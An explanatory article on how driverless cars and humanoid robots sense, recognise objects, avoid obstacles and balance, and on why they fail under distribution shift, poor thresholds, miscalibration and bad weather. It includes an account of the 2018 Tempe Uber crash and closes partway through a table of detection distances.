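# Recognition, obstacle avoidance and balance in driverless cars and walking robots: how they work and why they fail

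## How driverless cars and walking robots turn sensor readings into movement

A driverless car steers, accelerates and brakes with nobody at the controls. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs such cars as taxis in American cities. They had driven more than 170 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025, according to *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026). A humanoid robot has two legs, two arms and roughly human proportions. Much of the research on walking uses one humanoid, the Unitree G1.

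Driverless cars and humanoid robots both have to recognise what is around them and avoid hitting it. The humanoid also has to balance. Four wheels keep a car upright, but a standing humanoid topples unless its motors keep correcting its posture.

Driverless cars and walking robots both run software in a loop that repeats many times a second, which roboticists call the sense-plan-act cycle. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) splits the cycle into four steps. Sensors record the surroundings, perception software uses the recordings to identify objects and places, planning software picks a course of action, and low-level controllers carry it out. Engineers call this closed-loop operation because each action changes what the sensors record next. An error in one cycle can therefore make the next one harder.

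### One cycle of a car

As a car travelling at 40 mph approaches a cyclist, its cameras record images, and its lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, records a cloud of points. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the classical sequence of steps that follows. Perception software first locates an object (detection), assigns it to a category such as "cyclist" (classification), and links detections from successive moments into one object with a position, a speed and a history (tracking). A prediction module then forecasts where the cyclist and other road users will go over the next several seconds. The planner chooses a path and speed for the car, and the controller converts them into steering, throttle and brake commands. A detailed stored map often supplies the lanes and kerbs, so the software does not have to work them out from scratch.

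He and Shi (2025), in *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured how long these steps take on a full-size car running Autoware, an open-source driving system. The lidar delivered ten sweeps a second, each of 115,200 points, and seven cameras delivered between 42 and 120 frames a second. The software took an average of 522 milliseconds to get from sensor data to a driving decision: about 91 to prepare the data, 31 to locate the car, 281 for perception and 119 for planning. About 369 of those milliseconds were spent passing messages between programs.

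At 40 mph a car covers 1.79 metres every 100 milliseconds, so it travels a little over nine metres during the average delay, before any command reaches the brakes. In the slowest one per cent of cycles the delay exceeded a second, or about 18.5 metres. The true figures are worse, since He and Shi left out the time the sensors need to capture a scene and the time the brakes need to act. But this was one research vehicle, and a commercial robotaxi with purpose-built software may well be quicker. He and Shi estimate that a more efficient way of passing messages would cut the average to 290 milliseconds, though they installed it in only one module and calculated the rest.

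Slow software also loses data. *ADPerf* (2025) timed Autoware's obstacle detection in a simulator at 128 milliseconds per lidar frame. This was too slow to keep up with the sensor, so Autoware left 6.8% of the frames unprocessed. Apollo, another open-source system, dropped more than half of its frames when they arrived at 20 a second.

### One cycle of a humanoid

In *Hiking in the Wild*, Zhu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) had a Unitree G1 robot climb stairs, cross gaps and run at up to 2.5 metres a second. The robot relies mainly on proprioception, the sensing of its own joints, forces and body motion. Here, that means the angle and speed of each joint, how fast the body is turning, and which way gravity points relative to the body. A camera adds 60 depth images a second, in which each pixel records a distance. A person sets the desired speed and direction by remote control. A policy, which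 is a learned function from observations to actions, takes all these inputs and outputs a target angle for each joint 50 times a second.

No sensor on a humanoid directly measures how fast the body is moving over the ground, so the software must either estimate this velocity from other readings or work without it. *HuMBLE* (2026) feeds an estimate into its policy. Zhu and colleagues instead give their policy a short history of sensor readings. During training, they gave the true velocity only to a second network, which scored the policy.

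The target angles still have to become torques, the turning forces at the joints. The usual rule is

$$\tau = k_p\,(a - q) - k_d\,\dot{q}$$

where $a$ is the target angle, $q$ the actual angle and $\dot{q}$ the speed of the joint. The first term acts like a spring that pulls the joint towards its target, and the second like a damper that stops it from overshooting. *SSR* (2026) lists the settings for a 39-kilogram humanoid, the AgiBot X2: for the knee, $k_p$ is 120 and $k_d$ is 4. In the usual units, a motionless knee that is 0.1 radians (about six degrees) short of its target gets 12 newton-metres. If it is already closing on the target at one radian a second, it gets 8. A last step, which *HumanoidNDM* (2026) spells out, cuts the torque off at what the motor can deliver, so a target angle that would save the robot on paper may be out of reach of its hardware.

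These loops run inside one another at different speeds. In *CAP* (2026), a network that summarizes recent camera and body readings updates 10 times a second, the policy 50 times, and the joint-control loop 500 times. The policy uses the network's latest summary. At 50 updates a second, each update has 20 milliseconds, and the network in *iGPC* (2026) takes about 18 milliseconds even on a powerful graphics card.

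Finding a route can take longer than correcting a stumble. A route is still usable after a few tenths of a second, by which time a correction to a stumble is of little use. *Efficient Autonomous Navigation of a Quadruped Robot in Underground Mines* (2026) reports a median of 176 milliseconds from lidar scan to velocity command on a four-legged robot, well within the 400-millisecond planning cycle.

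Zhu and colleagues tested in simulation how much the camera helps the robot. Without depth images, it still climbed stairs by feel in 95% of attempts, but it crossed gaps in only 68% and never got onto a high platform. When they replaced the camera images with a map of ground heights refreshed 10 times a second, success on stairs and gaps hardly fell, but success on small boxes dropped from 99% to 15%. The map differed from the images in form as well as refresh rate, so the slower rate may not fully explain the drop.

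### Separate modules or one network

The car described above is a modular system, with one program per task and a fixed format for the data each passes to the next. Engineers like this design because they can find a fault and fix or replace one part without changing the rest. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes three drawbacks. A perception module may score well on detection measures that have little to do with driving well, a prediction module may produce forecasts that the planner cannot use, and each handover discards information from the original sensor data. If the format for a cyclist includes only position and speed, for example, the planner receives no sign that the cyclist glanced over their shoulder before a turn.

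The alternative is to learn the whole mapping from sensors to driving. In early versions, a network took in a camera image and put out a steering command. The term "end-to-end" now covers a wider range of systems. Guan and colleagues point out that many current ones still contain objects, maps and other recognisable structure, and that they count as end-to-end because training optimises all of it for the final driving behaviour. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo also describes end-to-end as a way of training in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Training passes the error in the final decision back through the network and adjusts every part, whether there is one or several.

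Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system with three components. A fast component fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects. A slower vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, handles scenes that need interpretation, such as a burning vehicle on a road whose lanes are physically clear. The third component uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and generate the car's path. The system is trained end to end but still represents objects explicitly, and separate onboard software checks each path before the car follows it. Waymo (2026) still described the same pairing of fast and slow components in August.

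The remaining disagreement is about how much structure to keep. Ashok Elluswamy, who heads AI at Tesla, concedes that a modular system was much easier to debug, but Tesla dropped it because human values proved so hard to write into code. Dmitri Dolgov, co-chief executive of Waymo, calls a single undivided network "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale. His side argues that large language-based models respond slowly and unpredictably, judge positions poorly, and are hard to validate, whereas engineers can check a list of detected objects against the objects that were there. Each man was defending his own company's design, and neither offered a measurement. The Understanding AI article suggests that the real differences may be smaller than either side admits, which seems right given how much structure remains in "end-to-end" systems.

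Walking robots have changed in the same way. Roboticists used to coordinate each movement with hand-written equations for a simplified body. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026), they now use countless simulated runs to train networks that control the whole body. The policy of Zhu and colleagues turns depth images directly into joint targets, without building a map. The final step, the spring-and-damper rule, is still a fixed, hand-written formula.

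### When the world differs from the training data

Any learned part of these systems can fail when the cases it meets in use differ from its training examples. Let $x$ be an input, such as a camera image or a set of joint readings, and $y$ the right answer, such as "cyclist" or the correct next action. Training examples come from a probability distribution $p(x, y)$. Under distribution shift, the cases met in use come from a different distribution, $q(x, y)$. Training makes the average error small under $p$ but does not guarantee a small average error under $q$. Testing on held-back examples does not measure the error under $q$ if those examples also come from $p$.

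A joint distribution can be factored in two ways, as $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$ or as $p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$, and any of these factors can shift. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the standard definitions for the first three cases below.

In **covariate shift**, the inputs look different but the right answer to a given input stays the same, so $q(x) \neq p(x)$ while $q(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x)$. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. *CAP* tested its walking humanoid with the depth camera partly covered and with images spoiled by flashes, neither of which changed the ground or the right step.

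**Changed frequency (prior probability shift).** The classes become more or less common, so $q(y) \neq p(y)$, but each one looks the same as before, so $q(x \mid y) = p(x \mid y)$. For example, there may be more cyclists than in the training data. When the evidence is weak, a classifier's output depends heavily on how common each class was in training. Suppose a dim shape is five times as likely to appear when a cyclist is present as when one is not. In a town where cyclists are present in 1% of cases, the chance that the shape is a cyclist is about 5%. In a town where they are present in 10%, it is about 36%, but a network trained in the first town would still estimate about 5%. Similarly, if stairs appeared in one in twenty of a walking robot's training runs and the robot is then used in a stairwell, a faint ridge in the depth image is far more likely to be a step than its training implied.

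**A changed rule (concept shift).** Here $q(x) = p(x)$ but $q(y \mid x) \neq p(y \mid x)$, so the same input calls for a different action. Hodge and colleagues mention a car designed for American roads and imported to Britain. A view of an empty two-lane road can be nearly identical in both countries, but the car should keep right in America and left in Britain. Friction can cause the same problem for a walking robot. A depth camera records the shape of a floor but not how slippery it is, so a dry floor and a freshly waxed one can give the same image and need different steps.

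Sometimes an input is of **a wholly new kind**, one that has positive probability under $q$ but none under $p$. A sign detector built for Europe, for example, has no correct category for a Chinese traffic sign. (Hodge and colleagues count new categories as "label shift", a term that other writers use for a change in how often each category occurs.) A walking robot can also put itself in a new situation. In the trials of Zhu and colleagues, the robot's foot sometimes slipped after landing on the edge of a stair. The slip threw the body into positions that training had not covered, and the robot fell at once.

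Real shifts are seldom this pure. Nightfall changes how a pedestrian looks, and also how many pedestrians there are.

### The operating domain, and what an average hides

Since no training set covers everything, developers restrict where a system may run. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) defines the operational design domain, or operating domain for short, as the operating conditions under which a system "is specifically designed to function". These include places, weather, times of day and types of road. According to the international specification in iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles*, only a car at level 5, the top of the industry's scale of automation, would have no such limits. Under guidance from the University of York, the developer must show that the vehicle is safe inside the domain, detects when the conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. A developer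 who cannot show safety inside the domain may have to shrink it.

Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* reports that California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways from 11 November 2026 because, the state said, they had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market, as ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) confirms. Until then, the cars' operating domain had included freeways in five of Waymo's 13 areas.

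A model can therefore perform poorly even inside its domain. Hodge and colleagues describe two ways this can happen, again using traffic signs. A sign may be so rare that the training set holds only a few images of it. The model may also fail to learn a sign that is in the data, because the developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score.

The overall score is a poor guide to such gaps, and the arithmetic is simple. If rare situations make up a share $\varepsilon$ of driving, the average failure rate is

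$$(1 - \varepsilon)\,e_{\text{common}} + \varepsilon\,e_{\text{rare}}$$

Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) give an idea of $\varepsilon$ in *WOD-E2E*. They searched 6.39 million miles of Waymo's driving logs for rare and difficult scenes, such as furniture on the road or a flock of birds. Automatic rules picked out 0.1% of the miles, and human reviewers kept about a third of those, leaving 0.03%. At that share, a system that fails in 0.1% of common situations would have an average failure rate of 0.10% if it handled every rare one perfectly and 0.13% if it failed in all of them. Few tests would detect the difference. Yet 0.03% of 170 million miles is about 51,000 miles. The true share may be higher, because the search relied on labels from Waymo's software and could have missed hazards that the software overlooked.

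Zhu and colleagues found the same problem in a legged robot. They trained one policy with a penalty for stepping on edges and one without. In simulation, both crossed deep gaps in more than 99.9% of attempts. On the physical robot, the policy trained with the penalty succeeded in eight of ten attempts and the other in three of ten. Ten trials give only a rough rate, but a drop from over 99.9% to three in ten is far too large to be luck. The simulated average was accurate for the simulator, where edges rarely cause a slip.

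Developers of the best-known humanoids acknowledge that their robots still have limits. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics answered "Not reliably" when Quanta Magazine asked whether his company's robot could handle any set of stairs or any doorway.

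## How a machine recognises objects, and how recognition fails

A camera image reaches the software as a grid of numbers and a lidar sweep as a list of points in space. Nothing in either one marks where a cyclist ends and the road begins. The detector is the software that turns those numbers into statements such as "pedestrian, here, this tall, score 0.81". *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector* (2021) writes each statement as

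$$d_i = (k_i,\, b_i,\, c_i)$$

where $k_i$ is a category, $b_i$ a box around the object and $c_i$ a confidence score between 0 and 1. Each of the three can be wrong while the other two are fine.

### From pixels and laser points to a labelled box

The detector first computes features, which are lists of numbers describing each part of the scene. For a camera image, a neural network slides small filters over the image. Early filters respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to combinations of these, such as a wheel or a pair of legs. The result is a grid coarser than the original image, with one list of numbers per cell. For lidar, the software groups nearby points into cells and computes a similar list for each.

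Next, the detector proposes candidate boxes. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple method. For every position in the feature grid, the network estimates how likely it is that a pedestrian is centred there, how tall the pedestrian is, and how far to shift the box to fit. Many newer detectors place boxes in three dimensions and start from a fixed number of "queries", which are lists of numbers that the network refines against the features until each list describes one possible object. The detectors tested in *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) use 900 queries. From each query, the network calculates a position, size, heading and velocity, and a score for every category on a fixed list. The list has ten categories in nuScenes, a widely used collection of city driving recordings,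 and three in another collection, KITTI.

Most of the candidates are useless, so the software discards any that score below a threshold. Several of the remaining boxes may surround the same person. To find these duplicates, the software divides the area that two boxes share by the total area they cover. Two equal boxes 40 pixels wide, one shifted 10 pixels sideways, share 30 pixels of width out of 50, which gives 0.6. Feifel and colleagues set the limit at 0.5, so the software would keep the higher-scoring box and delete the other. This step can go wrong in a crowd, because the boxes of two pedestrians may overlap just as much when one stands partly behind the other. The software then deletes one pedestrian's box and misses that person.

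### Where to set the threshold

Engineers set the threshold, as *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) explains, and moving it reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The invented scene below has five pedestrians, and the detector has produced seven candidate boxes labelled "pedestrian".

| What is really there | Score | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.2 |
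|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian on a crossing | 0.94 | found | found | found |
| Pedestrian at the kerb | 0.81 | found | found | found |
| Figure on a bus poster | 0.66 | discarded | false alarm | false alarm |
| Pedestrian half hidden by a van | 0.58 | missed | found | found |
| Post box | 0.35 | discarded | discarded | false alarm |
| Pedestrian in dark clothes | 0.22 | missed | missed | found |
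| Shadow | 0.12 | discarded | discarded | discarded |
| Pedestrian behind a bin | no box | missed | missed | missed |

At a threshold of 0.7, the detector misses three people and raises no false alarms. At 0.5 it misses two people and raises one false alarm, and at 0.2 it misses one and raises two. No threshold would let it detect the pedestrian behind the bin, because it never produced a box there.

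Feifel and colleagues measured this trade-off on real street photographs. They trained 44 pedestrian detectors, all designs from 2022 or earlier, and focused on the 348 pedestrians who matter most, those in clear view and within about 22 metres. That is roughly the distance the team calculated for an emergency stop from 30 km/h. Even with the threshold at 0.01, close to its minimum, seven of the detectors missed one of these people. The others found everyone at some threshold, but they also reported phantom pedestrians, meaning boxes with no person anywhere near them. When each detector was set to miss the fewest nearby people, the lowest rate was 0.48 phantoms per image, or almost five a second at ten images a second. Tracking would remove many of them, since a phantom often lasts for only one frame, but a car that braked for the rest would be unpleasant to ride in and dangerous to drive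 behind.

The best threshold also varied widely between detectors that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training, so engineers have to reset the threshold whenever they retrain a detector. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018) found that the best thresholds clustered around 0.3 for one well-known detector and 0.7 for another, and that using a single threshold for all categories suppresses detections in some and produces many false alarms in others. *Probabilistic Object Detection* (2018) criticises tests that assume the best threshold, because a car on the road cannot know what that is for the scene ahead. Recent methods still tune the thresholds once, on data resembling the training set. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) argues that this does not guarantee any particular miss rate in other conditions.

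### An object that is not on the list

Suppose a detector's list contains only pedestrian, cyclist and car, and a deer is standing at the roadside. The network gives each category a raw score $z_k$, and a common formula, the softmax, turns these into shares that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the raw scores are 3 for pedestrian, 1 for cyclist and 0 for car, the system labels the deer a pedestrian with a score of 0.84. Raw scores of −7, −9 and −10 would also give 0.84, because the formula depends only on the differences between them. The final score can therefore be the same whether the evidence is strong for one category or weak for all of them.

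Some detectors partly avoid this by adding a "background" category, and others by scoring each category separately, so that the deer can score low on all of them. In both cases the software may then miss the deer altogether instead of mislabelling it. Training makes a missed detection more likely. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) points out that people who label training images leave everything outside the boxes unmarked, and the network learns to treat it as background. If the training images contain unlabelled deer, the network is therefore trained to ignore deer.

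A longer list of categories helps only with the objects someone thought to add. A catch-all category such as "other" lets the system register an object it cannot identify, and some systems run a separate test for inputs unlike their training data. But the label "other" gives the planner very little information, as the crash in Tempe showed.

### What a score of 0.8 means

A score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of being right only if the detector is calibrated. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) defines a calibrated detector as one whose detections at 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. Ordinary training does not ensure this. It keeps pushing the score of a correct answer towards 1 long after the network has the answer right, so the scores drift towards the extremes while accuracy on new images stays the same.

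To measure the gap, researchers sort detections into bins by score and compare the average score in each bin, $\bar{s}_b$, with the share that were right, $\pi_b$:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_b w_b\,\lvert \bar{s}_b - \pi_b \rvert$$

where $w_b$ is the bin's share of all detections. Say that 100 detections score about 0.9 and 80 of them are right, while another 100 score about 0.6 and 55 are right. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, and the calibration error is 7.5%.

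On ordinary nuScenes data, Beemelmanns and colleagues found a calibration error of 8.6% for a camera-based detector and 15.5% for a lidar-based one. The lidar detector was more accurate, so a better detector does not necessarily give better-calibrated scores. They then used a standard method to correct the scores, fitting a curve for each category on a separate set of recordings to map the detector's score to the share of detections that were right. Applying these curves to later scores reduced the error to 3.0% for the camera detector and 1.9% for the lidar detector.

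This is a large improvement, but it has limits. On artificially damaged data, the corrected scores were off by 7.4% and 7.1%, compared with 13.0% and 22.5% without the correction. A refinement that lowers the score of objects unlike those in training reduced each error by only another 0.2 percentage points. The correction also left the detectors' accuracy essentially unchanged, because it changes the scores attached to the boxes and finds no new objects.

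The nuScenes test is also lenient about position. It counts a detection as correct if its centre lies within two metres of the true centre, and two metres can separate a cyclist beside the car's path from a cyclist in it. When Beemelmanns and colleagues gave detections less credit the further their boxes were from the true position, the camera detector's error rose from 8.6% to 27.2%, and the same repair reduced it only to 22.9%.

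Calibration also doesn't account for missed pedestrians, the error that matters most for safety. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that a missed pedestrian has no box and so no score. A detector could therefore be perfectly calibrated and still miss half the people in the street.

### What the label decides

A bounding box is of little use to the planner without a label, because the planner relies mostly on the label to predict where the object will be in two or three seconds. A car in a traffic lane will probably follow the lane, whereas a person standing in the same spot may walk in any direction. The label also determines right of way, since a driver must yield to a pedestrian on a crossing but not to a traffic cone. Finally, it indicates how serious a collision would be, so the car can brake hard for a child despite the risk of being hit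 from behind, and avoid taking that risk for an empty carrier bag.

A wrong label can therefore do harm even when the bounding box is perfect. The most dangerous mistakes are confusions between objects that move differently. If the software mistakes a van for a lorry, its forecast of the vehicle's movement hardly changes.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet (107 metres) away and travelling at 44 mph, and the software tracked her until the crash. The software could label her a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", but it never labelled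 her a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | other | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
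| 1.5 | other | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, directly ahead |

NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, an earlier document from the same investigation, explains that the software estimated where an object was going from its label and, while the label stayed the same, its previous positions. Whenever the label changed, the software ignored the earlier positions and treated her as a new object. Calculating speed takes at least two positions, so the software usually treated new objects as stationary. If a label lasted long enough for the software to use her movement, it combined that movement with the assumption that vehicles and bicycles follow their lane. She was walking across the road the whole time, but none of the predicted paths crossed the car's until 1.5 seconds before impact.

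Even if the software had correctly labelled her as a pedestrian, it might not have predicted her path. It assigned pedestrians a goal only near a crosswalk, and there was none where she crossed. Elsewhere, it could predict a crossing from a person's measured velocity, provided that it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. Uber trained its human operators to expect jaywalkers, but the software's design, in the words of the NTSB, "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". One passage in the final report also attributes the missing label to the lack of a crosswalk, but the report's description of the software suggests that the lack of a crosswalk affected the prediction of her path and that the classifier failed separately.

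At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software recognised an emergency, which its designers had defined as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g) or for a very abrupt change in braking. It then suppressed braking for one second, without alerting the operator. Uber had added this delay because it was worried about false alarms. Like the detection threshold, the delay reduces false alarms at the risk of a slower response to a real person. The car covered about 19 metres during that second. By then the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision, and in that case the design called for an audible alert and a gentle slowdown, and ruled out braking hard just to reduce the force of the impact. The car was doing 39 mph when it hit her.

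Recognition was only one of the failures. The operator, whose job was to take over, had been streaming a television show on her phone, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, partly because Volvo's radars and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path. Its braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed the sensors worked ideally.

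After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and to brake without the one-second delay. In the company's simulation, the new version classified the woman as a pedestrian at 88 metres and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. This shows that the changes addressed this crash, but it is weak evidence about how the software would handle a different one, because the engineers already knew what it had to get right.

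### Predicting occupied space instead of objects

Occupancy prediction can avoid some of these problems by estimating only which parts of the surroundings are full. It divides space into small cubes, called voxels, and estimates whether something fills each one. A region 80 metres square and 6.4 metres high, cut into 40-centimetre cubes, contains 640,000 voxels. The approach comes from indoor robots, according to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), and it preserves shapes that a box loses. A box around a lorry with a ladder sticking out must either cut off the ladder or include a lot of empty air. Occupancy prediction also handles the deer better, because a deer fills voxels even if it isn't on the software's list of categories.

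A planner needs confirmation that the road ahead is clear, but a conventional detector reports only the objects it found. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* argues that such a detector gives no measure of uncertainty for the area outside the boxes it draws around objects, so the absence of a box may mean an empty road or a missed pedestrian. The paper proposes estimating directly how likely a stretch of space is to be empty.

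The usual task in occupancy research is now "semantic" occupancy, in which each filled cube also gets a category from a fixed list. *Dr.Occ* (2026) predicts semantic occupancy from cameras around the car. *Collaborative Perceiver* (2025) uses occupancy to improve an ordinary box detector, so the two methods can work together. *ProOOD* (2026) deals with objects from outside the training data, and *VoxSAOR* (2026) with uncertainty in the predicted categories. Semantic occupancy still has the old difficulties with lists and scores, but a planner can steer around a filled cube even if its category is wrong.

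The system marks a cube as filled when a learned estimate passes a threshold, so it can still miss obstacles or report ones that aren't there. A kerb or a plank on the road takes up only a fraction of a 40-centimetre cube. Smaller cubes need more computing, because halving their width multiplies their number by eight.

A walking robot can do a lot with shape alone. The hiking humanoid of Zhu and colleagues climbed stairs using depth images, without labels identifying them as stairs. But a low step and a sleeping dog can have much the same shape, so a robot may need more than shape to avoid stepping on the dog.

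A car loses more by not labelling objects, because it can't infer right of way, how much harm a collision would do, or what an object is likely to do next from occupancy alone. In Tempe, a plain occupancy map 2.6 seconds before impact would have shown something solid in the next lane and a clear lane ahead. The software reached about the same conclusion at that moment, having just relabelled the pedestrian as a bicycle and predicted that she would stand still. A map that also estimated how the filled cubes were moving could have shown them heading into the car's path without a label. It still could not have distinguished a person, who may stop or turn back, from a runaway shopping trolley.

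## What happens to recognition when conditions change

A detector's miss rate measured on a set of recordings holds only for conditions like those in the recordings. Night or low sun changes how a pedestrian looks in the image but not the correct label, so the change is usually a covariate shift. More varied training data can help with this, but it helps much less when darkness or fog has removed information before the signal reaches the software. How much is lost depends on the physics of each sensor.

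### How darkness and weather affect each sensor

A camera counts the photons, or particles of light, that reach each pixel. Even under steady light, the count varies at random by about its own square root. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons is off by about 1%, and one that collects 100 is off by about 10%. A longer exposure gathers more light, but a car at 40 mph moves more than half a metre in 30 milliseconds, which blurs nearby objects in the image.

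In glare, pixels that face the sun record their maximum value whatever else is in front of them. Light also scatters inside the lens and brightens the rest of the image. Suppose one pixel receives 100 photons from a pedestrian's coat and another receives 50 from the road behind her. The difference of 50 is five times the random variation in the brighter count, which is about 10. If scattered light adds 1,000 photons to each pixel, the difference is still 50, but the variation rises to about 33, so the coat barely stands out from the noise.

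Fog scatters light on its way to the camera, and contrast falls with distance $d$ as

$$C(d) = C_0\,e^{-\beta d}$$

where $C_0$ is the contrast close up and $\beta$ depends on how thick the fog is. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which 5% of the contrast is left. For a visibility of 100 metres, $\beta$ is about 0.03 per metre, and a pedestrian 50 metres away keeps 22% of her contrast.

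Lidar works in complete darkness because it supplies its own light. But the light crosses fog twice, out and back, so the return from an object is multiplied by $e^{-2\beta d}$. At 50 metres in the same fog, about 5% of the clear-air signal comes back. Droplets, snowflakes and spray also reflect part of the pulse and produce points in empty air. A wet road can reflect the pulse forwards like a mirror, so stretches of road go missing from the point cloud.

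Car radars use waves about four millimetres long. Fog droplets are hundreds of times smaller and hardly disturb them, but raindrops are closer in size, so heavy rain weakens the signal somewhat. Long waves also give poor detail. The smallest angle a radar can resolve is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. For an antenna ten centimetres wide, that is 0.04 radians, or two metres at a distance of 50 metres, so the echo of a pedestrian beside a parked van can disappear into the van's much stronger one. Radar also measures how fast an object is approaching, which would help to pick out a pedestrian walking towards the car, but one crossing at right angles approaches at nearly the same speed as the lamp posts around her.

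Mud on a camera lens or lidar window blocks part of the view until it is cleaned off. Radar waves pass through dry dust, but a layer of wet snow absorbs them.

Walking robots that use depth cameras have additional problems. Many of these cameras project a pattern of infrared light and calculate distances from where it lands. Sunlight can hide the pattern from the camera, and glass or a polished floor can make the camera report a false depth or none at all. Joint sensors work the same in any light, which is why Zhu and colleagues' humanoid could still climb stairs without its depth images.

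### When a second sensor helps

Imagine a car whose camera misses 1% of pedestrians in clear air and 60% in fog. Its lidar has the same miss rates, and it is foggy 5% of the time. Each sensor misses about 4% of pedestrians overall. Multiplying the two overall rates suggests that both miss the same pedestrian in about 0.16% of cases. The true figure is 1.8%, more than ten times as high, because almost all the double misses happen in fog. (Both figures assume that within a given kind of weather the sensors fail independently. If they also share other causes of failure, the result is worse still.)

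Used alone, a radar that misses 20% of pedestrians in any weather would miss about five times as many as the lidar. But if it replaced the lidar, the camera and radar together would miss only 0.8%, less than half as many as the camera and lidar, because fog does not affect the radar.

In the calculation, a pedestrian counts as detected if either sensor detects her. A car using this rule would also get the false alarms of both sensors. Real systems therefore need a rule, usually a learned one, for what to do when the sensors disagree. A network trained mostly in clear weather may learn to rely on the camera even in conditions where the camera is unreliable.

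### From damaged photographs to a test track

In 2019, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published ImageNet-C, an early standard test of recognition under changed conditions. They took photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted by object, and applied 15 kinds of artificial damage, including noise, blur, fog and snow, each at five strengths. A standard network of the time lost about half its accuracy. For ObjectNet, released the same year, Andrei Barbu and colleagues had people photograph household objects at odd angles and in unexpected rooms, and accuracy fell by 40 to 45 percentage points.

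Larger models with broader training have since recovered much of that loss. CLIP, which OpenAI trained in 2021 on 400 million images with captions, scored 72% on ObjectNet, while an older network that matched it on ordinary ImageNet photographs scored 33%. But both test sets consist of still photographs with one main object each, and they don't measure how far away a car's software could detect an object.

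Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Characteristics Distance*, studied recognition in different conditions on a test track in Virginia that has towers for making rain. They drove a car with cameras, radar and lidar past a red saloon and a dummy pedestrian, and labelled 1,231 camera images taken at distances from 4 to 250 metres. The four conditions were a clear day, a rainy day, a rainy night, and a rainy night with streetlights.

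For each image, the team multiplied the detector's confidence by the overlap between its box and the true one (shared area over total area). The result, $y$, is high only if the detector is both confident and accurate about position. The perception characteristics distance (PCD) is then

$$\text{PCD} = \max\{x : P(y > y^{*}) > p^{*}\}$$

This is the farthest distance $x$ at which $y$ exceeds a chosen quality $y^{*}$ with more than a chosen probability $p^{*}$. To estimate the probability, the team fitted a smooth curve to the average of $y$ as a function of distance and used a statistical test to find where the spread of $y$ changes.

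The spread matters because a detector can do well on average and still be erratic. If $y$ averages 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.05, it exceeds 0.5 about 98% of the time. If the standard deviation is 0.2, it does so only 69% of the time, which is too seldom for a planner that requires 90%. In a highway recording, one detector's confidence in the car ahead stayed above 0.9 at close range but fluctuated beyond 70 metres and fell as low as 0.24, although the car was in view throughout.

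The definition picks the farthest distance that passes but doesn't require every nearer distance to pass too, so a detector could qualify at 80 metres and still perform poorly at 50. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) reports an example from a drive at 10 mph towards a stop sign with a person standing partly in front of it. The detector's confidence started high and then dropped as the car came closer.

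Jiang and colleagues, who presented the work at CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, in June 2026, averaged PCD over many pairs of thresholds to get one number per detector. These are the averages in metres:

| Detector | Car, clear day | Car, rainy day | Car, rainy night | Dummy, clear day | Dummy, rainy day | Dummy, rainy night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 104.9 | 57.2 | 3.8 | 25.3 | 18.7 | 4.6 |
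| Grounding DINO | 92.7 | 86.6 | 29.6 | 22.4 | 12.6 | 14.1 |
| YOLOX | 73.1 | 52.4 | 23.8 | 13.5 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
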